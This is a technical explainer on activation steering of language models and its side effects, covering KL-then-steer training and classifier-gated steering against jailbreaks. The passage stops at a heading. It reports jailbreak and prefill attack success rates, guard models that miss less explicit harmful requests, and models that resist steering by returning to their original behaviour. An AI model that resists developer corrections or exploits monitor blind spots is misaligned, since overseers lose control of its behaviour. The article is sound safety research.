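# Steering language models without side effects: changing one behaviour of a deployed model by contrastive steering

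## How contrastive steering works and why it has side effects

Contrastive steering changes a language model's behaviour without altering its weights (the numbers learned in training). A developer collects examples that show some behaviour and examples that do not, then takes the difference between the model's internal states on the two groups. Adding this difference to the internal state as the model runs usually strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it usually weakens the behaviour. Researchers have used the method on flattery, refusal, truthfulness, emotional tone and topic, among other things.

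Contrastive steering appeals to developers who need to correct a model after release, because a correction takes minutes to compute and can be switched off at any time. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers usually lack. The correction often also causes unintended changes, called side effects. Most of the evidence on side effects comes from open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters (weights), far smaller than the leading deployed models of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to those larger models.

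### The steering rule

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the activations and adds the result to them, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every later layer works from that total, so anything added at one layer can affect all the layers after it. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every possible next token.

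The correction is a steering vector, a fixed direction in the space of activations. It is usually the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with the behaviour minus the average on examples without it.

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

Here h(x) is the activation on example x at a chosen layer and token position. The first sum runs over the n₊ examples that show the behaviour and the second over the n₋ examples that do not. Where the examples come in matched pairs, v is simply the average difference within a pair. To steer, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activations as the model generates text:

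h′ = h + kv

The multiplier k is the steering strength. A positive k should strengthen the target behaviour, a negative k should weaken it, and k = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

**Example: steering with two numbers per activation**

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two examples with the behaviour give (3,2) and (5,4), which average to (4,3). Two examples without it give (1,1) and (3,3), which average to (2,2). The steering vector is the first average minus the second, v = (2,1).

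A new request produces the activation (1,1). Steering at k = 0.5 changes it to (2,1.5). If the first number tracks the target behaviour and the second tracks, say, formality, steering also makes the model more formal. The vector has a formality component because the examples with the behaviour were slightly more formal on average. Raising k increases both changes in the same proportion.

### Origins of the method

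Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze a small model, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and used gradient descent (many small adjustments that reduce an error) to find a vector that made it produce a given sentence. Each sentence needed its own search, but they also found that the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative reviews could flip the sentiment of a new review. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) avoided the search by running the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the idea to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking, and described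 ways to remove a direction from the activations as well as add one. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Later papers often cite this work under its lead author's former name, Rimsky.

Contrastive Activation Addition became the standard version of the method. Each contrast pair is a multiple-choice question written out twice, once with the answer "A" and once with "B", and one of these answers matches the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the activation at the answer letter in each copy, averaged the differences between copies, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the larger model, the average probability of a corrigible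 answer (one that accepts changes from the model's developers) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at k = 1 and fell to 0.45 at k = −1. The average probability of a sycophantic answer (one that tells users what they want to hear) changed little, from 0.63 to 0.56 when they subtracted the sycophancy vector and to 0.60 when they added it.

In the same experiments, Panickssery and colleagues checked for lost ability using questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge across 57 subjects. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. The steered versions scored between 0.57 and 0.65, and the researchers concluded that steering had no significant effect. This may understate the loss. Each question had only two options, so guessing scores 0.50, and a fall to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. The lowest scores, 0.57 and 0.58, came from subtracting the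 hallucination and sycophancy vectors, as a developer would to suppress those behaviours.

Anyone using the method still has to choose the layer, the token positions and the strength by hand:

- **Layer.** Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect on held-out questions. This was layer 13 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger. Turner and colleagues also found the middle layers most effective.
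- **Token positions.** Turner and colleagues added their vector near the start of the prompt, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition leaves the prompt alone and changes everything after it.
- **Strength.** Panickssery and colleagues limited k after seeing that larger values degraded the text. A value of k from one experiment means little in another, because both vectors and activations differ in size between layers and models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. Even at equal length, some directions disturb a model more than others.

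### Why other things change

#### The pairs differ in more than the behaviour

A difference-in-means vector contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of examples. If only the behaviour differs, the vector isolates it. But *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the groups often also differ in length, syntax, wording or answer format, and that the vector may pick up any of these.

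Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a flaw. They built steering vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from the same number of examples with about 90% from one topic. They used a variant of the difference in means that subtracts the average over all concepts. With the skewed examples, the vectors pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 means identical directions). The steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction following, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.583, so the topic very likely caused the drop. However, a 90% skew is extreme, and a careful developer would probably notice it.

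Other flaws are harder to notice. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model of about one billion parameters that labelled almost every inference as valid. It was right 99.6% of the time when the conclusion followed from the premise, but always wrong when the conclusion contradicted it, such as in the step from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". They computed a vector from the model's successes and failures and applied it only to the kinds of inference the model got wrong. Accuracy on those rose to 100%, which looks like a repaired ability to reason.

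They then applied the same vector to the inferences that the model already handled, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the steered model labelled valid inferences as contradictions. On the failing items, the correct answer had almost always been "contradiction", so the vector mainly carried a preference for that label. Tests on unrelated subjects would have missed the damage, because the label is never an answer to a trivia question. This result comes from one very small model steered at a late layer, close to the output, where a preference for particular words is easiest to inject.

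Balancing the examples does not fully solve the problem. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined 40 datasets on two chat models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. They randomised whether the behaviour appeared as answer A or B, and as "Yes" or "No" where that applied. The vectors still worked better when the behaviour was paired with a particular letter or word, which varied by dataset. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs, which an average effect can hide.

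#### Directions for different features overlap

Even perfect pairs might not give a vector that changes only one thing. Many researchers think models represent features such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in the activations. A model has far more features to represent than it has numbers per token, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading account of this, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that models fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few of the features are active at once.

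The effect on steering follows from the rule itself. Suppose later layers read some other feature along a direction u of length 1, so that its value is the dot product h·u. After steering, the value becomes:

h′·u = h·u + k(v·u)

The other feature moves by k(v·u), which is zero only when the two directions are at right angles. In the two-number example, v·u is 1 for the second axis, so k = 0.5 moved the value on that axis by 0.5. Steering also adds v whether or not the text relates to the behaviour, which undoes the arrangement that keeps interference low when the model runs normally.

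The overlap between two behaviour vectors is only a rough guide to how far steering one behaviour will move the other. Raj measured the angles between behaviour vectors and found that they predicted this effect significantly but only modestly. Later layers transform the activations in ways that a dot product doesn't capture.

#### Strong steering produces unfamiliar activations

During training, the later layers learn to work with the activations that earlier layers normally produce. A large enough kv may push the activations outside their normal range, and the output can then break down. When Subramani and colleagues steered the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment, the output didn't change at strengths of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 the model wrote "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter".

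In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this trade-off on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote matched pairs of answers, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite. They used the relative probability of the two answers to measure the model's leaning towards the concept, and their combined probability to measure its ability to give a valid answer. As the steering strength increased, the leaning changed linearly at first, then levelled off. Validity was highest near zero strength and declined on either side. Past some point, raising k therefore changes the leaning very little but can still reduce validity. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the region where training concentrated them. Their curves fit that explanation well, but they assumed the region exists and did not map it.

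*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Ordinary steering in a straight line moved the model's answers far from their normal patterns. Steering along a curved surface fitted to the model's real activations kept the answers close to those patterns and moved them smoothly from one day to the next.

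Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors, and searches for a matching prompt on three open models found none. This does not show that steering is harmful. The possible prompts form a countable set of points in a continuous space, so even a tiny, harmless addition will almost certainly miss all of them. But the theorem means that testing the unsteered model, with however many prompts, cannot replace testing it with steering switched on.

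### Measuring side effects

A developer can measure how much steering changes a model's output before asking whether the change is good or bad. The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. For a steered distribution P and an unsteered distribution Q, it is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token)/Q(token))

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the steered model gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical distributions give zero. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.082, so the order matters slightly. A low value on ordinary requests suggests that steering has left the model's responses mostly unchanged, but a high value needs a closer look because harmless changes of wording and wrong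 answers both raise it.

More specific tests depend on the kind of side effect.

Steering can also reduce a model's ability on unrelated tasks. To measure this, researchers compare the model's scores on standard benchmarks with and without steering. Raj uses MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). The results depend a good deal on the test. Turner and colleagues, who did not test reasoning, found that a vector for the topic of weddings had a negligible effect on factual completions. But when they used steering to change the sentiment of film reviews, the text became roughly 1.5 to 3 times less fluent, as measured by the probability another model assigned to it.

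To check whether steering one behaviour shifts another, researchers steer the first and measure the second, for example by adding a refusal vector and then asking questions about sycophancy. With multiple-choice questions, they measure the probability the model gives to the answer that matches the behaviour. For free text, they usually have a second language model judge the answers. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. They warned that its ratings can depend on how the scoring instructions are worded, and checked a sample by hand. Multiple-choice results alone are a weak guide to free-text behaviour, since Raj found that the effects carried over unevenly.

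Steering can weaken a model's safety. The main measure of this is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. Pham and colleagues measured it while deliberately steering a model towards compliance, using 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to decide which answers were harmful. The same test can show a side effect when the steering has another aim, if the developer also runs it on the unsteered model. With 100 instructions, each answer changes the rate by one percentage point, so a difference of two or three points between the runs may be noise.

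## KL-then-steer: training a model to tolerate steering

Steering can disturb a model partly because its training never included steered activations. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, June 2024) proposed including them in training. Its method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes a model so that steering barely changes its answers to ordinary requests, and then steers the fine-tuned model. The paper was an early attempt to treat side effects as the main obstacle to steering a released product. All its steering experiments use one model, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, released in 2023.

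### The case for control after release

Developers can't find every failure before release. Even after they test and train against known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), people keep discovering new ones. The right level of caution may also change after release, for example when a developer gives the model web search or access to sensitive documents.

Developers usually correct a deployed model by retraining it, which changes it for everyone. Most requests are harmless and need no correction, and an update that fixes one jailbreak may break software that many customers have built on the model's existing behaviour. Stickland and colleagues therefore argue for flagging suspicious requests and steering only those, in addition to occasional retraining to remove known weaknesses. A developer can apply a different vector to each request in a batch, and can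 change the steering strength without training.

Any system that flags requests will sometimes flag a harmless one, and the steered model will then answer it. Side effects matter most in these cases. If steering makes the model much worse at ordinary work, the developer must either accept poor answers for some users or steer too weakly to stop the attacks.

Under this argument, KL-then-steer also has a drawback, because it changes the model's weights for every user. The developer has to make that change once, before the failure appears. This is worthwhile only if the same training works for steering vectors that nobody has computed yet.

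### How the training works

The method steers every token at layers 2 to 22, with a separate vector for each layer. The training vectors come from contrasts between sentences about a bad concept, such as crime or anger, and sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis or science. After training, the developer chooses a steering vector to suit the failure they want to correct. To counter jailbreaks, Stickland and colleagues used a difference in means computed from pairs of responses to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying.

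Each training step works as follows:

1. Decide at random whether to steer this batch. In the final version, 12.5% of batches stay unsteered.
2. If steering, pick a concept at random, draw 5 to 10 sentence pairs for it, and compute the difference in means.
3. Multiply the vector by a random strength k between −c and c, where c is the maximum strength. The training therefore covers both directions and a range of strengths.
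4. Run the steered model on a batch of 16 ordinary requests from UltraChat, a large collection of chat conversations.
5. Measure the KL divergence from the original, unsteered model, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

As a formula, the training minimises:

E[ KL( P_v(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x) ) ]

Here x is the ordinary request and the text so far. P_v gives the next-token probabilities of the model being trained, with the vector v (already multiplied by k) added to its activations. Q gives the original, unsteered model's probabilities, and E is the average over requests, vectors and strengths. Because the steered probabilities come first, the penalty is heaviest when the steered model favours a token that the original model would almost never produce.

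**Example: one training step**

Suppose a training step draws the concept "crime" and a strength of −0.4, and the request asks for a binary search in Python. At one point in the answer, the original model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two possible next tokens, while the steered model assigns 0.5 to each, as in the earlier example of KL divergence. The step changes the steered model's weights slightly so that its probabilities move towards 0.7 and 0.3. The original model stays fixed throughout training.

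Stickland and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank, which was 128 here. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at this rank trains about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. One pass through 200,000 UltraChat examples took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

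The unsteered batches are meant to preserve the model's behaviour when no vector is applied. Without them, the trained model scored 6.44 on a helpfulness test with steering off, compared with 6.63 when 12.5% of batches were unsteered. Using a wider range of concepts made little difference (6.49). Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's outputs worked less well than the KL penalty, and a reinforcement learning variant gave similar results but took about ten times as long.

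The training objective penalises every effect of steering, including the one the developer wants. If steering only moved a later feature by k(v·u), as in the simple formula for overlapping directions, the shift would be the same for every request, so removing it on ordinary requests would also remove it on attacks. Real models have nonlinear layers, so fine-tuning can suppress a vector's effect on some requests and leave it in place on others. Stickland and colleagues rely on this. They trained on ordinary questions and expected the suppression not to carry over to jailbreak prompts, which look very different. They accept that in theory the training could weaken steering for any behaviour, and they base their argument on the results.

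### Effects on attacks and helpfulness

Stickland and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as maths, coding and role-play. GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. They estimate that losing one point can be roughly equivalent to halving the computation spent on pretraining.

They measured attack success in two ways. The first was their own benchmark of requests in 14 categories, some given alone and some placed inside one of ten known jailbreak formats. GPT-3.5 graded each answer from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as a successful attack. The second test used 50 harmful requests and a stronger "prefill" attack, in which the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

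The table omits the minus sign that the paper uses for steering strengths. "LoRA" here means a separate add-on trained for harmlessness.

| Model | Strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
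| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Prompt: suspicious request | 0 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Prompt: suspicious user | 0 | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| LoRA | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| LoRA | 0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| KL-then-steer + LoRA | 0 | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| KL-then-steer + LoRA | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

At a strength of 0.75, the original and trained models have the same attack rates, and the trained model is more helpful, scoring 5.17 against 4.67. But each scores much lower than it did without steering. The original loses 1.86 points and the trained model loses 1.46, so training reduces the loss by only about a fifth. At a strength of 0.5, they lose 0.48 and 0.20 points, so training reduces the loss by more than half. A developer using KL-then-steer would therefore probably choose the lower strength, particularly since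 the higher one barely reduces jailbreaks further.

Small differences in these scores mean little. With steering off, the trained model scores 0.10 higher than the original, although it was trained only to imitate the original. Some of that gap is likely noise, since the test has only 80 questions. Some may also come from selection, since Stickland and colleagues tried four training setups and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. The 0.38 gap at a steering strength of 0.5 is harder to explain by noise or selection.

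Steering the trained model at 0.5 improves safety modestly, lowering jailbreak success from 20.4% to 17.7%. Judging from the paper's description, the benchmark has between about 900 and 1,800 prompts, so a change of one or two percentage points could be chance. In the prefill test, each request counts for two points, so the trained model's fall from 90% to 88% is a difference of one request.

The grading instructions also affect the results at high strength. Stickland and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to mark nonsense as harmless. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but it means steering can lower the jailbreak rate by making the text incoherent. Some of the improvement at 0.75, where helpfulness fell sharply, may come from incoherent answers instead of refusals. The benchmark also counts milder faults, such as a false claim to have internet access, so the jailbreak rate doesn't measure only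 dangerous help.

### Comparison with prompts and fine-tuning

Instead of steering, a developer could add a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. Stickland and colleagues tried two warnings, one saying that the request seemed suspicious and the other that the user seemed suspicious. Both reduced jailbreaks, but helpfulness fell to 3.54 and 4.44 respectively because the model refused too many harmless requests. Adding steering at 0.25 cut jailbreaks further, to 10.2% and 13.7%, and slightly raised helpfulness. They tested only two prompts, both strongly worded, and a milder one might have done better.

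Fine-tuning is a much stronger alternative to KL-then-steer. Stickland and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Half of the 768 training examples came from the same harmlessness data as the steering vector, and half were ordinary conversations. After about 50 minutes of training, the model had a jailbreak rate of 14.3% and a helpfulness score of 6.43 without steering. KL-then-steer at 0.5 has the same helpfulness score but a jailbreak rate of 17.7%, after 12 hours of training.

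Steering adds little to this add-on. Steering the LoRA model at 0.125, without the KL-then-steer weights, lowers the jailbreak rate by 0.9 points and helpfulness by 0.26. Merging in the KL-then-steer weights halves the loss in helpfulness to 0.13, and the jailbreak rate is still 0.8 points lower than with LoRA alone. Neither of the full combination's differences from LoRA alone is clearly more than noise. Stickland and colleagues suggest that steering may add so little because the vector and the add-on came from similar data.

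The remaining argument for steering is flexibility. A developer can swap the vector or change its strength immediately, and separately for each request. Stickland and colleagues also point out that a rank-128 add-on needs about 512 times as much extra computation as adding a vector. But that is only about 2 million operations per token at each layer, and a layer of this model has roughly 200 million weights, so the add-on increases the work by about 1%. A developer can also switch a LoRA add-on on and off for each request. Steering is still faster to change, but 50 minutes of training is short compared with the testing that either change would need before release.

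### The reported 44% reduction

The paper's abstract gives a larger benefit than its main results support. According to the abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while keeping the model almost as helpful as the original. The introduction pairs the same figure with a 1.5% loss on MT-Bench. But the best KL-then-steer result in the main table is a drop in jailbreak success rate from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third, with a 3.5% loss on MT-Bench.

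A 44% reduction would bring the jailbreak rate to about 11.4%. The closest KL-then-steer result is in an appendix, where Stickland and colleagues combined the method with a much smaller LoRA add-on of rank 1. With steering, that model had a jailbreak rate of 10.6%, a reduction of 48%, and scored 6.10 on MT-Bench, a loss of 6.6%. No result in the paper has both a 44% reduction and a 1.5% loss. The 44% figure may come from an earlier run, and Stickland and colleagues repeated it in the abstract of their NeurIPS workshop version later in 2024.

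Most of this reduction comes from the LoRA add-on. The rank-1 add-on alone brought the jailbreak rate down to 12.9%. Steering the model with this add-on but without KL-then-steer training brought the rate down to 7.7%, lower than any result with KL-then-steer. Helpfulness was only 0.09 points worse than in the full combination, a difference that is probably noise. KL-then-steer training therefore made the combined system less robust to these attacks, probably without making it more helpful.

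### Steering a new behaviour without further training

KL-then-steer looks more useful if one round of training prepares a model for many later corrections. To test this, Stickland and colleagues took the model they had trained for the jailbreak experiments and steered it against sycophancy. They used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and added a user's suggested answer to each. They built the steering vector from 40 separate examples, each pairing a response that followed the user's suggestion with one that gave the correct answer.

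| Model | Strength | Chose the user's suggestion | Correct answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 71% | 28% | 6.53 |
| Original | 1 | 41% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Original | 1.5 | 28% | 33% | 6.13 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 68% | 28% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 1 | 35% | 41% | 6.61 |
| KL-then-steer | 1.5 | 22% | 39% | 6.24 |
| Original + prompt | 0 | 56% | 34% | 6.45 |
| Original + prompt | 1 | 18% | 32% | 6.33 |

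At both strengths, the trained model followed the user's suggestion less often than the original, gave more correct answers and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. At a strength of 1, it also answered 44% of questions correctly when the user made no suggestion, compared with 37% for the original.

However, ordinary steering accounts for most of the improvement. At a strength of 1, it cuts the original model's sycophancy from 71% to 41% and lowers its MT-Bench score by only 0.08 points, so KL-then-steer had little damage to prevent. The paper's conclusion reports a 45% reduction in sycophancy, which again doesn't quite match the detailed results, where the fall from 68% to 35% is a reduction of 49%.

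A system prompt telling the model to use its own judgement reduced sycophancy less than steering did. Using both together reduced it most but also lowered accuracy, so a low sycophancy rate is a poor target on its own. At a steering strength of 1.5, the model with the prompt chose the user's suggestion only 9% of the time but answered just 23% of questions correctly, fewer than with no correction.

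The test supports the idea of preparing a model in advance, because the training vectors were for crime, anger and similar concepts, not sycophancy. But it covered only one new behaviour, on the same small model.

### Whether the training weakens useful steering

So far, there is no sign that KL-then-steer cancels the wanted effect. At a strength of 0.5, steering lowers jailbreak success by 2.7 percentage points in the trained model and 1.0 in the original. At 0.75, the reductions are almost equal. On the prefill attack, steering at 0.75 lowers success by 16 points in the trained model and 18 in the original, and that two-point gap is a single request.

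Stickland and colleagues say steering still works on jailbreaks because those prompts are unlike the training data, but this explanation may not be right. The sycophancy questions are fairly ordinary, and steering remained just as strong on them. At a strength of 1, it lowered sycophancy by 33 points in the trained model and 30 in the original. The training may suppress only vectors similar to those it used, in which case the choice of vector also matters. The paper does not report a direct test, which would be to add jailbreak prompts to the training data and see whether steering then stops working on them.

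Some indirect evidence comes from Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*. They fine-tuned seven models with steering vectors switched on, to teach them to report when someone was steering them and towards what. They then tried to steer five of these models into answering factual questions wrongly, and in all five the steering succeeded more often than before the training. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

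The likely reason is that the trained models stayed fluent. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained version still wrote normal sentences, though they often contained the wrong answer that the vector steered it toward. This supports the hope behind KL-then-steer that a model can learn to tolerate a vector without learning to ignore it, but only partly, because the two training objectives are quite different.

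The same experiments show that fine-tuning with vectors switched on can do serious harm. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before it. This damage occurred even though half the training data was ordinary instructions. The KL-then-steer model showed no comparable loss with steering off, probably because its training repeatedly compares it with the original model.

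Other results suggest that training can make a vector less useful. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, added vectors during fine-tuning to help models learn from example answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with one of their methods scored 64.1% on GSM8K with no vector applied at test time, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Steering the trained model at test time removed the gain. The test questions closely resembled the training questions, so this result is consistent with the view that, after training, steering still works mainly on unfamiliar requests.

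Models may also learn to resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that the models sometimes stopped, said they had made a mistake and returned to the question while the vector was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction made the behaviour more common. A developer who trains a model to answer normally under steering should therefore check that later steering can still correct its behaviour, especially if the model is large.

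### Limits and later work

Stickland and colleagues describe steering as a useful addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement, and find that it still reduces performance somewhat even after KL-then-steer training. None of the trained models brought jailbreak success below 10%, so they advise against relying on the method where a single failure would be serious. Steering also leaves harmful knowledge in the model, and a developer could use the same technique to encourage bad behaviour. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't cover attackers who know about the steering and adapt to it.

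As of December 2026, no team appears to have published a replication of KL-then-steer on a newer model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the original paper as evidence that steering has side effects, but does not include the method among the 23 it tests or in its longer catalogue. The original paper also proposed steering only the requests that a classifier flags, and more later work has followed that proposal. Later methods also use KL penalties, but to choose the steering change itself.

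The closest later method is *STR*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who do not cite KL-then-steer. They replace part of one layer with a new component and train only that component, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training has three goals of equal weight:

- strengthen the target behaviour when steering is on
- keep the model's answers to harmful requests close to the original's when steering is on
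- keep its answers close to the original's when steering is off.

The first goal directly addresses the weakness in KL-then-steer by rewarding the desired effect. After training, the developer computes a new steering vector for the modified model.

Yu and colleagues steered three models towards corrigibility and checked whether this made them answer more harmful requests. In Gemma-3-12B, ordinary contrastive steering raised the attack success rate from 10.9% to 32.8%. Steering the modified model gave a rate of 12.3% and slightly higher corrigibility than ordinary steering (84.1% against 81.5%). In Gemma-3-4B, the modification lowered the attack success rate under steering from 45.9% to 14.5%, but also slightly reduced corrigibility. The 1,073 test requests came from three datasets not used in training.

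These improvements are much larger than KL-then-steer's, but they address a narrower problem. Yu and colleagues specified before training which behaviour to strengthen and which to protect, and tested only that pair. A developer facing an unexpected failure would probably have to train a new component for it. KL-then-steer doesn't require the behaviours to be specified in advance, which is its main attraction for a model already in use.

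*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by building control into pretraining. A separate channel, which the user's prompt cannot alter, gives its 3-billion-parameter model a description of the text it should produce. The model responded more strongly to steering than comparable open models did to prompts or steering vectors, and it stayed fluent. This approach requires training a new model from scratch, so it cannot correct one that is already deployed.

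## Steering only the requests that need it

Conditional steering tests each request and adds the steering vector only when the test flags that request. Requests that are not flagged get exactly the answer the unsteered model would have given. This limits the number of requests that steering can damage, whereas KL-then-steer reduces the damage that steering does.

The results then depend on how well the test separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If it misses a harmful request, the model answers without steering, and if it flags a harmless one, the steering has its full side effects on the answer.

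### Using a classifier as the switch

Stickland and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat with two classifiers. The first was a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. They trained it on 7,500 requests, half of them harmful, to estimate the probability that a request is harmful. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute because the model already produces the activations.

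The probe worked poorly on early layers, so it was placed at layer 20, near the end of the steered layers. Most of those layers have already run by the time the probe classifies a request, so a live system would have to process the request twice or begin most of the steering late. The experiment avoided this problem by generating both steered and unsteered answers and using the probe to choose between them.

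The second classifier was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model with 8 billion parameters. Using it roughly doubles the memory needed. It classified all the MT-Bench questions as safe, while the probe classified 80% as safe. On the attack benchmark, the probe flagged 67% of requests and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%. Some of the unflagged requests were not clearly harmful, such as requests for fiction about a crime.

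The table gives the results at a steering strength of 0.5.

| Model | Requests steered | Jailbreak success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Original | All | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Original | Flagged by probe | 19.6% | 6.43 |
| Original | Flagged by Llama Guard 2 | 20.0% | 6.53 |
| KL-then-steer | None | 20.4% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | All | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | Flagged by probe | 19.6% | 6.59 |
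| KL-then-steer | Flagged by Llama Guard 2 | 19.2% | 6.63 |

Stickland and colleagues describe the original model with Llama Guard 2 as comparable to the KL-then-steer model without a classifier. The comparison is fair for helpfulness, where the original model scores slightly higher (6.53 against 6.43). But its jailbreak rate is 20.0% against 17.7%, which is barely better than no steering.

In the KL-then-steer model, steering every request lowers jailbreak success by 2.7 points, while steering only those flagged by Llama Guard 2 lowers it by 1.2. Steering only flagged requests therefore loses more than half of the benefit, even though the classifier flags 70% of the attacks. These differences are small enough to be noise, but another plausible explanation is that the easiest requests to flag are those the model would refuse anyway, where steering gains nothing. In *Safety Monitors Mostly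 Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a guard model flagged only 26% of the less explicit harmful requests that the target model had answered, which supports this explanation.

### The cost of false alarms

If steering harms all harmless requests about equally, the average loss of helpfulness is easy to estimate:

average loss = (share of harmless requests flagged) × (loss when steered)

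Steering at a strength of 0.75 lowers the original model's MT-Bench score by 1.86 points. The probe wrongly flags 20% of the questions, so the average loss should be about 0.37 points (0.2 × 1.86).

The paper's appendix has no score for the probe at a strength of 0.75, but its scores at 0.5 can be used to check the formula. Steering every request at 0.5 lowers the original model's score by 0.48 points, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.10 with the probe, which matches the measured loss. For the KL-then-steer model, the predicted and measured losses are both 0.04. The close agreement is partly luck, since the probe flagged only about 16 questions, but assuming that the loss is spread evenly across questions looks reasonable here.

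The average loss comes entirely from one in five requests, which lose the full 1.86 points. The same people may be affected repeatedly, because their regular work may trigger the test, as a security researcher's would.

**Example: one million requests**

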